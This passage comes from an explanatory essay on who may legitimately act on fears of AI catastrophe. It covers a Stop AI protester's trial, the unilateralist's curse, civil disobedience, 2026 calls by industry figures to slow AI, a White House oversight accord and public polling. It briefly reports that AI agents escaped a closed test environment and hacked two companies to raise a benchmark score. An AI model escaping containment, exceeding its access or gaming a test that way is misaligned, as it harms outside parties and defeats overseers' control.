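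The judge must give this instruction if the defendant asks for it and has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept the defence. According to International Business Times UK, the jury rejected Kaufmyn's necessity argument, so Begert presumably let them consider it, which would mean he thought a reasonable jury could agree with her.

According to the official notes to the instruction, the threatened harm in a necessity case is in the immediate future. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". That is much slower than a fire, but it could still require urgent action, just as someone who has swallowed a slow poison may need the antidote today even if she would not die until next week. Reichstadter made a similar argument when he said that humanity was being pushed towards a cliff and nobody knew how close the edge was. The danger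 from AI is harder to confirm than poisoning, though, because a doctor can test for poison, while forecasters who have studied AI for months disagree by centuries about when the danger would arrive.

Kaufmyn also had to have acted to prevent the harm, like someone who drags an unconscious man out of a fire. But the doors that Stop AI chained led to a closed office, and OpenAI trains its models in data centres elsewhere. The blockade could reduce the risk of extinction only indirectly, by drawing enough attention to change what other people did.

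The offer of the pavement makes the second element difficult for her. If the aim was to get attention, she could have sought it legally a few feet away. She could reply that years of legal protest had not stopped the companies, and that an alternative that never works isn't adequate.

Californian law gives some weight to this sort of reply in cases of prison escape. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2764. Escape* (2006) covers prisoners who break out to avoid being harmed, and it cites People v. Lovercamp (1974). The court accepted that a prisoner might have to flee a threatened attack if a history of futile complaints showed that another would be useless. But these prisoners have a right to protection that the authorities are failing to give them, whereas AI safety advocates have often lost an argument about policy. Campaigners can think that California's governor was wrong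 to veto SB 1047, the 2024 AI safety bill, but their side got a hearing in the legal process.

Kaufmyn had a better case on the third element. The announcement of the verdict mentions no injuries, although District Attorney Brooke Jenkins accused protesters of endangering public safety. Chaining an exit can endanger anyone inside, but that danger is small next to human extinction. If the blockade did nothing to prevent extinction, however, even a small danger was greater than the one she avoided.

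She seems sincere, since she was ready to go to jail and said so before the trial. But the fourth element requires that she believed the blockade was necessary, not just that AI might kill everyone. She might have thought it was a good way to get publicity without thinking it was the only way.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who signed both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition, helped her on the fifth element. He testified that developers of increasingly capable AI should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. Weeks earlier, a federal judge had barred him from discussing extinction when he appeared as an expert in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

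Russell could help show that a reasonable person might fear advanced AI. He also argued that letting private companies create such risks for their own gain was the more unreasonable course. That is a strong criticism of the companies, which have no mandate either. But a jury could accept all of this and still doubt that a reasonable person would think chaining a door was necessary.

The law has good reason to require more than sincerity, because otherwise anyone with a grave enough fear could lawfully shut any building. The notes to the instruction say that the necessity defence isn't available to people who interfere with someone else's constitutional rights, such as demonstrators at an abortion clinic. Many of those demonstrators sincerely believe that they are saving lives.

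The sixth element is the easiest to prove, since Kaufmyn had no part in building OpenAI's models. But a defendant who fails to prove even one element loses the defence.

### What the verdict can show

A jury doesn't give reasons. One juror may have thought talk of extinction was science fiction, while another may have agreed with everything Russell said but thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the pavement. Both would have voted to convict. The verdict shows that the jurors thought she had broken the law and had not proved the whole defence, but not whether they thought AI was dangerous.

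Both sides saw a broader meaning in the verdict. Jenkins said it sent "a resounding message" that protesters may not endanger public safety to achieve their goals. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that it had made her "disappointed in humans", and she was surprised that the jury had convicted her after hearing Russell.

Before the trial, Stop AI said that this would be the first time a jury of "normal people" was asked about the threat of extinction. But the jurors had to decide whether one woman had a legal excuse for what she did on one afternoon, so it would have been a mistake to treat either verdict as the public's answer. An acquittal would not have been a vote for the permanent, worldwide ban on AI development that Stop AI demands.

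Kaufmyn's own reasons also went well beyond survival. She told Democracy Now! from jail that AI might kill everyone, but she also blamed it for mass surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israeli attacks on Palestinians in Gaza, and said it was "fueling a fascist state". She is entitled to all of these reasons. She had already served short jail terms over several decades for protests about nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine.

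But these other reasons make it harder to present the blockade as done on everyone's behalf, since people disagree deeply about Gaza and automation. Kaufmyn could speak for herself on all of these subjects, but anyone who claims to act on a universal interest has to separate it from causes that only some people share.

### When any one group can act for all

Reichstadter told KQED that direct action was the responsibility of "everyone who understands this threat". Each person has to judge for herself whether she understands it. Someone who overestimates the threat, or what a blockade would achieve, is more likely to act than someone who judges both correctly.

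Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people or groups want the same good outcome and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen think it would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway.

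Suppose that a certain action would do more harm than good, and that each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. A single group gets it right with probability 1 − p. If the groups judge independently, all of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 groups each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

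| Number of groups | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In a fuller version of the model, each group's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the group acts if its estimate is above zero. Even if the action is quite harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the errors below zero, the chance that at least one of four groups acts is about one half.

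AI safety groups are not fully independent, since they often read the same essays and apply to the same funders. This makes it less likely that at least one of them is wrong, but more likely that many are wrong together. If all 20 groups always made the same judgement, the chance that at least one was wrong would fall from 64 to 5 percent, but whenever one was wrong, all 20 would be.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first, or treat the decision of everyone else who could have acted not to do so as a warning sign. In one version of the model, with four groups, each should act only if its estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

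Protest only partly fits this model. Stop AI could chain a door without anyone's agreement, but it could not stop AI development that way, and the police removed the chain the same day. The larger effect may have been on other advocates, who might have to answer for a blockade they never joined, as some did for the 2023 pause letter. In August 2026, days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

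Violence would fit the model much better, because a single attacker can do irreversible harm and discredit everyone who shares his fears. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed came from Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. The group accused him of assaulting a fellow member and said it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company staff. He said he was no longer associated with the group and later went missing. Because of the curse, checks from colleagues are valuable, and Stop AI's public warning about him was one.

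The curse applies much less to warnings. Twenty groups may well produce one false alarm, but the other nineteen can say it's false, and the public can compare their reasons before acting. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, put the general rule as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Warnings that themselves contain dangerous information, such as instructions for building a weapon, are the exception.

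Requiring everyone to agree before anyone gives a warning would create the opposite problem. If each of 20 groups could block a needed warning and had a 5 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 64 percent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse applies to vetoes as well as actions.

The curse also gives advocates an argument against AI companies. If any one of several companies could launch a superintelligence, the company that most underestimated the danger might launch it first and expose everyone to the result. This would be far worse than a chained door, because nobody could undo it. The model also leaves out companies' desire for profit, which gives them a motive to underestimate the danger.

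Bostrom and colleagues concede, in a passage the reply quotes at length, that it isn't clear following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm, because mavericks and dissidents have often started what people now see as progress. A rule that restrained Stop AI might also have restrained Daniel Ellsberg, one of their examples, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War to newspapers in 1971.

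### Breaking the law to be heard

Kaufmyn has a better defence than necessity if we treat the blockade as an appeal to the public. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that usually aims to change a law or policy. People who engage in it appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and respect the law in general. They ask their fellow citizens to reconsider and leave the decision to them.

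On this account, Kaufmyn needed no mandate because she was not deciding anything for anyone else. She took part in the blockade openly, hurt nobody and went to jail. The office was closed, which weakened her claim that she was preventing a catastrophe but counts in her favour here, because the blockade inconvenienced few people. It was closer to a warning than to an order, though it broke the law to get people to listen.

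The two defences are hard to combine. Someone who pleads necessity says that she shouldn't be punished, while someone who practises civil disobedience accepts punishment as part of the protest. When an English judge sentenced four climate protesters in 2025, he told them that pleading guilty would have supported their comparison of themselves to civil rights protesters, who broke the law and accepted the consequences (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Sentence R v Daniel Knorr and others*, 2025). Kaufmyn also pleaded not guilty, but this seems a weak objection to her. She admitted what she had done, told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences", and used the trial to put her case to a jury.

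The judge also criticised the climate protesters for planning massive disruption "to force the government to act". This is the important limit on civil disobedience. A protest that delays people for a few minutes can persuade them, but one that makes life unbearable until the government gives in coerces the public instead of appealing to it. The February blockade stayed within that limit, but shutting down OpenAI's data centres for a month would exceed it.

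Rawls also thought that people should normally break the law only after ordinary appeals had failed, and mainly to protest violations of basic liberties. He worried that respect for the law might collapse if many groups with equally good causes broke it at once, so he thought that ideally they would coordinate. His worry resembles the unilateralist's curse, and it applies to AI safety groups as much as to anyone.

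Being jailed may help protesters get heard. An activist from the British climate group Just Stop Oil told the magazine Prospect that long sentences "turn us into people" whom the public can sympathise with, although the group remained unpopular. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, but Kaufmyn's jailing made news as far away as India. In a report by NDTV, the AI researcher David Krueger said she could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

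Kaufmyn played down the comparison, pointing to her short sentence. The public response also differed. After police arrested Parks in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat, most of the city's Black residents stayed off the buses for more than a year. They had not chosen her beforehand, but their boycott showed that they accepted the protest as their own. By contrast, about 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence outside San Francisco's City Hall.

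Stop AI had chosen that location because it was turning its attention from company executives to elected officials. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," Kaufmyn said. She hoped to persuade the city's board of supervisors, especially its president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College. Unlike Stop AI, the supervisors have a mandate, but it comes only from San Francisco voters and gives them no authority to impose the worldwide ban the group wants.

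## The 2026 appeals to slow AI and the replies of elected leaders

Kaufmyn could only ask city supervisors for help with a worldwide problem. In the second half of 2026, people with far more influence but no more of a mandate took similar warnings to the American government and the United Nations. Most of them worked for AI companies, and some ran those companies.

### A request for the means to slow down

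In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed testing environment. The agents reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

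Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the letter's full text. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

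This modest request won over some people who had rejected earlier appeals. Dean Ball, who had called the 2025 superintelligence statement silly and had since joined OpenAI, signed the letter. He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. The signatories still wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who signed promised to fight against a permanent pause.

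Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape and hack other companies, while signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous and defended it because it let more people sign, which it probably did. But the signatories seem to have played down their alarm, a different problem from the one Bliss found, which was advocates playing down their uncertainty with officials. An official who agrees to work on "emerging risks" may be agreeing to something milder than the signatories have in mind.

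The signatories don't speak for their colleagues either. By one early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories as anonymous.

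### Why companies asked a government to act

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, but both would do better if neither did. The table gives invented scores for two companies, with the first company's score first in each pair.

| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| First company slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
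| First company races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first company gains a point by racing, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both race and each score 1 when they could have scored 3. If a government imposed a 2-point fine on any company that raced, each would do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

But these scores leave out the danger that the signatories were warning about. Suppose the expected harm from a race lowers each company's score by 2 points, whether one company races or both do. A company whose rival slows should now slow, because it scores 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. If its rival races, it should still race, because slowing would not reduce the expected harm. Each company would slow if it could be sure the other would, so they need a way to check on each other more than they need a fine.

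If each company that races adds its own 2 points of danger, a company should slow down even when its rival races, because it would score −2 by slowing and −3 by racing. So a company is trapped only if its own work adds little to the danger, and a company that builds some of the world's most capable systems will find it hard to argue that its work does.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, rejected the companies' excuse at the UN Security Council in September. He said the race came from "choices made by the companies themselves", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Sam Altman partly agreed, telling the same meeting that companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again, as Zee News reported in *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

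### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the July letter. In September he went further and said companies should slow down now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

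Amodei didn't want companies to stop training models. He thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, he argued, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's argument that safety researchers learn fastest once they have an advanced system to study. Amodei also knows the harm delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

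His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

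Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei also insisted that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown and backed limits on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out what an American law should contain. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

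Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by then. The blogger Mowshowitz welcomed this in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but said that the companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, voluntary promises are already running into the commercial pressure that Amodei wants a law to overcome.

### Before the Security Council

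Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France had convened. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people should help to shape them, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Altman thus conceded that AI companies had no mandate to make these decisions alone, though his own company, OpenAI, continued to make many of them.

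Amodei asked for measures that every country might accept, including a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common tests for dangerous models and a system for telling other countries about AI incidents. The table lists each appeal's requests to others and what the companies committed to doing alone.

| Appeal | Asked of others | Undertaken alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for international work on ways to slow AI | Nothing |
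| Amodei's two essays | Common limits, an American law and talks with China | Anthropic admits evaluators and starts to follow some of the proposed rules |
| Altman in September | A larger role for governments in the main decisions | OpenAI admits evaluators and slows down alone if necessary |
| Amodei at the Council | A ban on AI-made biological weapons, common tests and incident reports | Anthropic slows "as much as necessary" to make each release safe |

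The promises to slow down are the vaguest. Anthropic would decide what counts as safe, so an outsider could hardly show that it had broken them.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose company had been the victim of the July attack, told the Council that "fear-based narratives" were a bad way to make decisions about AI. He thought the biggest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without, as dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hugging Face distributes open models, so he too had a commercial interest, but he also had more reason than most to be frightened by the attack.

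Governments disagreed as well, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart called for an international framework. China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise. The Security Council can adopt rules that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them.

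### Persuading legislators one at a time

The campaign group ControlAI tries to reach people with a mandate more directly, by briefing lawmakers and their staff. Its American director, Connor Leahy, signed the 2023 pause letter when he ran the AI company Conjecture. He wants governments to make creating superintelligence a crime, just as they bar private companies from building nuclear bombs.

Leahy told Democracy Now! that the main obstacle was awareness, because most people he talked to in Congress hadn't heard of the danger and were often very concerned once they had. He has testified to Congress, and he urged citizens to contact their representatives, but he didn't point to any bill or vote that had resulted. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems by December 2025, though signing is much easier for a legislator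 than voting for a law.

This method suits a group without a mandate because the legislator still makes the decision and answers to voters for it. But a legislator who has just learned of a danger from one campaigner has heard only one side. On Salkin's account, Leahy should tell her that informed people disagree with him, and she should also hear from an opponent like Ball.

### What elected leaders answered

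Trump rejected a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News later quoted him as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American control of the technology. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips.

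On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary accord, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

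- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The companies will meet to work out standards among themselves. The accord therefore resembles the first of Amodei's three steps but leaves out the other two, and it doesn't limit how fast a company can build.

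Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the officials are to work with consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The administration had also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the two countries planned further talks. These steps could make a future slowdown easier to arrange, roughly as the July signatories had asked, but Trump has shown no wish to arrange one.

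Other elected politicians wanted more. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had called in December 2025 for a pause in building new data centres, so that democracy could catch up with the technology. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace and let third parties verify it. The five signatories had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. The New York and California laws make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't limit how fast those developers work.

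Requests for action passed back and forth between the companies and government. In July the companies' employees asked the government for help, because no company would slow down alone. In September state legislators asked the companies to act, because governments were too slow. Amodei then asked for government support, and the White House answered with an accord under which the companies would police themselves. Voters who complain to either side about inaction will be told that it is waiting for the other.

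### Whether a refusal settles the matter

There is a good case that Trump's answer settles the matter for now. Asking a government to decide means accepting its decision, even if the answer is no. His answer was also unsurprising, since the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI because it supposedly hindered innovation. Trump won the election, and neither Amodei nor Leahy has a comparable claim to decide American policy.

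But that mandate is weak on this question. Few people can have chosen a president in 2024 mainly for his views on AI, and nobody then could have considered an attack by AI agents that took place in 2026. Congress has neither approved nor rejected a slowdown. The congressional elections of November 2026 gave voters little chance to settle the question, because the Democrats were divided, and someone who voted for a Democrat to slow AI down might have elected one who wanted to speed it up. One senior House Democrat had called for a freeze on building data centres, while others wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. Many senior Democrats preferred not to publish a plan for the most advanced AI until after the vote.

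Advocates may therefore keep pressing their case, and a mandate works better if they do, because voters can hold a president to account only for decisions they know about. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, argued that democratic decisions about AI are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information they need. Persistence can also succeed. After California's governor vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, Wiener returned a year later with a milder AI safety bill, which the governor signed, and nobody thinks he defied the voters by trying again.

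A company, unlike a campaigner, can also slow its own work without anyone's permission. But competition law generally forbids it to agree with rivals to produce less, because that harms customers, who might include a patient waiting for an AI-designed drug. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The state legislators have mandates from their districts, but they can't waive federal competition law in a letter. An agreement among a few companies about how fast everyone gets a new technology is a public decision, even if their motive is to keep people alive.

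The hardest objection to Trump's refusal comes from outside the United States. Americans can authorise their president to risk their own lives, but not the lives of Kenyans. International law has long recognised a similar principle. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms across the border in Washington state. In 1941 a tribunal ruled that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury in another. The ruling did not depend on whether Canadians approved of the smelter.

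However, the tribunal applied this rule only where the harm was serious and proven by clear and convincing evidence. Extinction would be serious, but experts dispute how likely it is. The ruling also shows who should bring the complaint. The US government pursued the case on behalf of its farmers, and Kenya's government could do the same for Kenyans. If a national mandate can't authorise a risk to everyone, other governments should have a say, and Britain and France were asking for one at the Security Council. But that doesn't mean the decision passes to a campaign group or to the head of an AI company, who lacks even a national mandate.

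The same reasoning applies to an American slowdown, which would also affect people abroad who had no vote on it. An advocate who complains that Kenyans have no say over the risk should therefore want to hear what Kenyans think of the slowdown.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

A warning is easy to believe when the person giving it has nothing to gain. The AI companies, however, are warning that a technology they build themselves may be disastrous. They know far more about it than outsiders do, so people should listen to them, but people will also want to know why the companies haven't slowed their own work.

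Amodei may have other motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published his September essay, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out the tension between asking for a slower pace and raising money to build more. Some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. A slowdown that applied to every company might also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

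We usually find a statement more believable when the speaker loses something by making it. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a company is afraid of its own product. If frightened companies would call for a joint slowdown 80 percent of the time, and calculating ones 40 percent of the time, such a call should raise your estimate only to about 18 percent. If frightened companies would halt their own training half the time, and calculating ones only 5 percent of the time, a halt should raise it to about 53 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a unilateral halt is better evidence of fear than a call for everybody to slow down.

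By this measure the evidence is mixed. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. Pausing is expensive, but a company with no fear of extinction might also stop work after such an embarrassing failure. The employees who signed the July letter took some personal risk, especially those who gave their names. But Anthropic may have had the highest share of signatories because people who worry about AI are more likely to join a company with a reputation for safety.

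The people building AI could be sincerely afraid and still be mistaken. They know a great deal about how their models behave, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly governments will react or how much risk a farmer in Kenya would accept for a better clinic. Their warning should therefore carry more weight than other people's on how the models behave, but not on the other two questions.

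Legislators could require companies to let independent evaluators examine their systems and publish what they find, as Amodei proposes. Legislators could then judge the systems from those findings without having to guess at the companies' motives.

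## Surveys and citizens' panels that asked about remedies

Elections have given voters little chance to choose between policies on advanced AI, so pollsters have asked people directly, and a few organisations have invited citizens to set their own priorities. Most of those consulted wanted stricter rules, but they agreed much less about which ones. The citizens who set their own priorities didn't put extinction first.

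### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) on 19 October, three days before it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence. The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It told them that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

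The table shows how people thought companies should proceed, using the firm's wording where it is in quotation marks.

| Superhuman AI should be | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| "never" developed | 30% |
| "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" | 34% |
| (no clear position) | 16% |
| "developed through normal business processes" | 11% |
| "developed as quickly as possible" | 5% |

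The 34 and 11 percent come from subtracting one published figure from another, and the missing 4 percent presumably weren't sure.

The institute's headline figure of 64 percent combines the 30 percent who said "never" with the 34 percent who wanted proof of safety. Both groups oppose building superhuman AI now, but they might disagree if scientists showed that it was safe. If the whole 34 percent then changed their minds, they and the 16 percent who already support building it would make up half the public, with 30 percent still opposed. The institute's statement requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts the ban, and half the public would hardly count as that, so the ban could remain even though many of the 64 percent no longer wanted it.

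The 5 percent includes only people who want superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute describes them as supporting "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", although the 11 percent who would leave development to normal business also seem fairly content with the status quo. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark restated the figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 percent includes that 11 percent and everyone without a clear position.

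People also rated reasons not to build superhuman AI. Potential extinction was a good reason to 66 percent of them, as was AI becoming impossible to control, and 65 percent said the same of concentration of power. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason. A few of them may welcome the end of humanity, but more of them probably doubted that it would happen or misread the question.

The institute concluded that the results signal "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to be cautious. Strictly speaking, the results give nobody a mandate, because the respondents didn't choose anyone to act for them and can't remove anyone who acts badly. Some had probably never thought about superhuman AI before the survey. They also didn't say whether the institute could speak for them, so the survey doesn't meet Saward's test of acceptance. When Bryson Gillette asked respondents whom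 they trusted for guidance on AI safety, one in five said no one.

The survey is more useful to people who already have a mandate. A senator can learn from it that her voters probably won't punish her for regulating AI, and she can use it to reject a company's claim that the public wants the company to race. The institute can fairly report what people said, but the survey doesn't entitle it to bargain on their behalf.

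### How likely, how fast and who decides

A voter can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want AI to slow down because she fears for her job, while another can think it quite likely and want his country to hurry so that a worse government doesn't develop advanced AI first. We can't infer from their views on risk or pace whom they would put in charge of AI.

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered American voters and about 120 AI researchers for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Participants used sliders to rate separately how likely each of 18 harms was in the next decade or two and how much it would affect society. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than dangers such as economic instability or lost privacy, but would do more damage. Voters rated both likelihood and damage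 higher than the researchers did.

The participants then chose whether AI progress should speed up, continue at the same rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Voters favoured slowing down more than the researchers did. Asked who should manage the risks, more than half of each group chose an option that combined treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental ones. About 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of researchers chose the companies. Someone who picked the international option might have wanted a treaty like MIRI's or just a bigger role for charities, so an advocate can't count these people as supporters of a treaty.

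These answers are old, and the sample of voters was small. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten American voters wanted careful development, while two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara also reported that voters were divided over who should regulate AI.

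Responses also depend on the country and on the answers offered. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from a technical university in Lausanne, reports a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31 percent chose the Swiss government and 7 percent chose international organisations. Another 27 percent said they didn't know, an option that Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't offer.

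### When a remedy has a rival or a cost

Support for a ban depends heavily on what people compare it with. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Policies on offer | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
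| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The ban covered systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 63 percent of voters chose the ban, but only 21 percent chose it over standards. A campaigner could accurately cite the first figure and an opponent the second. The answers don't conflict, since someone who likes standards best and no regulation least would choose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation.

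However, the wording favored the standards, which included guardrails to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons or from evading human control. If nobody knows how to build such guardrails, voters were comparing a ban with something companies can't yet deliver. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If companies can't do that for decades, the rule would work much like a ban.

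*AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, tested almost the same wording as the 2025 call for a prohibition. Sixty-nine percent agreed with it, 9 percent disagreed and 24 percent weren't sure. Another question asked voters to choose between two programmes. One combined human control with privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, while the other combined fast progress with light rules and narrow liability. Voters preferred the first by 80 percent to 10. A voter who wanted both strong privacy rights and fast progress had to give up one of them, and we can't tell from her answer how much it mattered to her.

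Some pollsters have mentioned a possible drawback of the remedy. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey by Change Research of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. In the firm's survey a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to keep that lead. Many people therefore want both, and would choose the rules if they had to.

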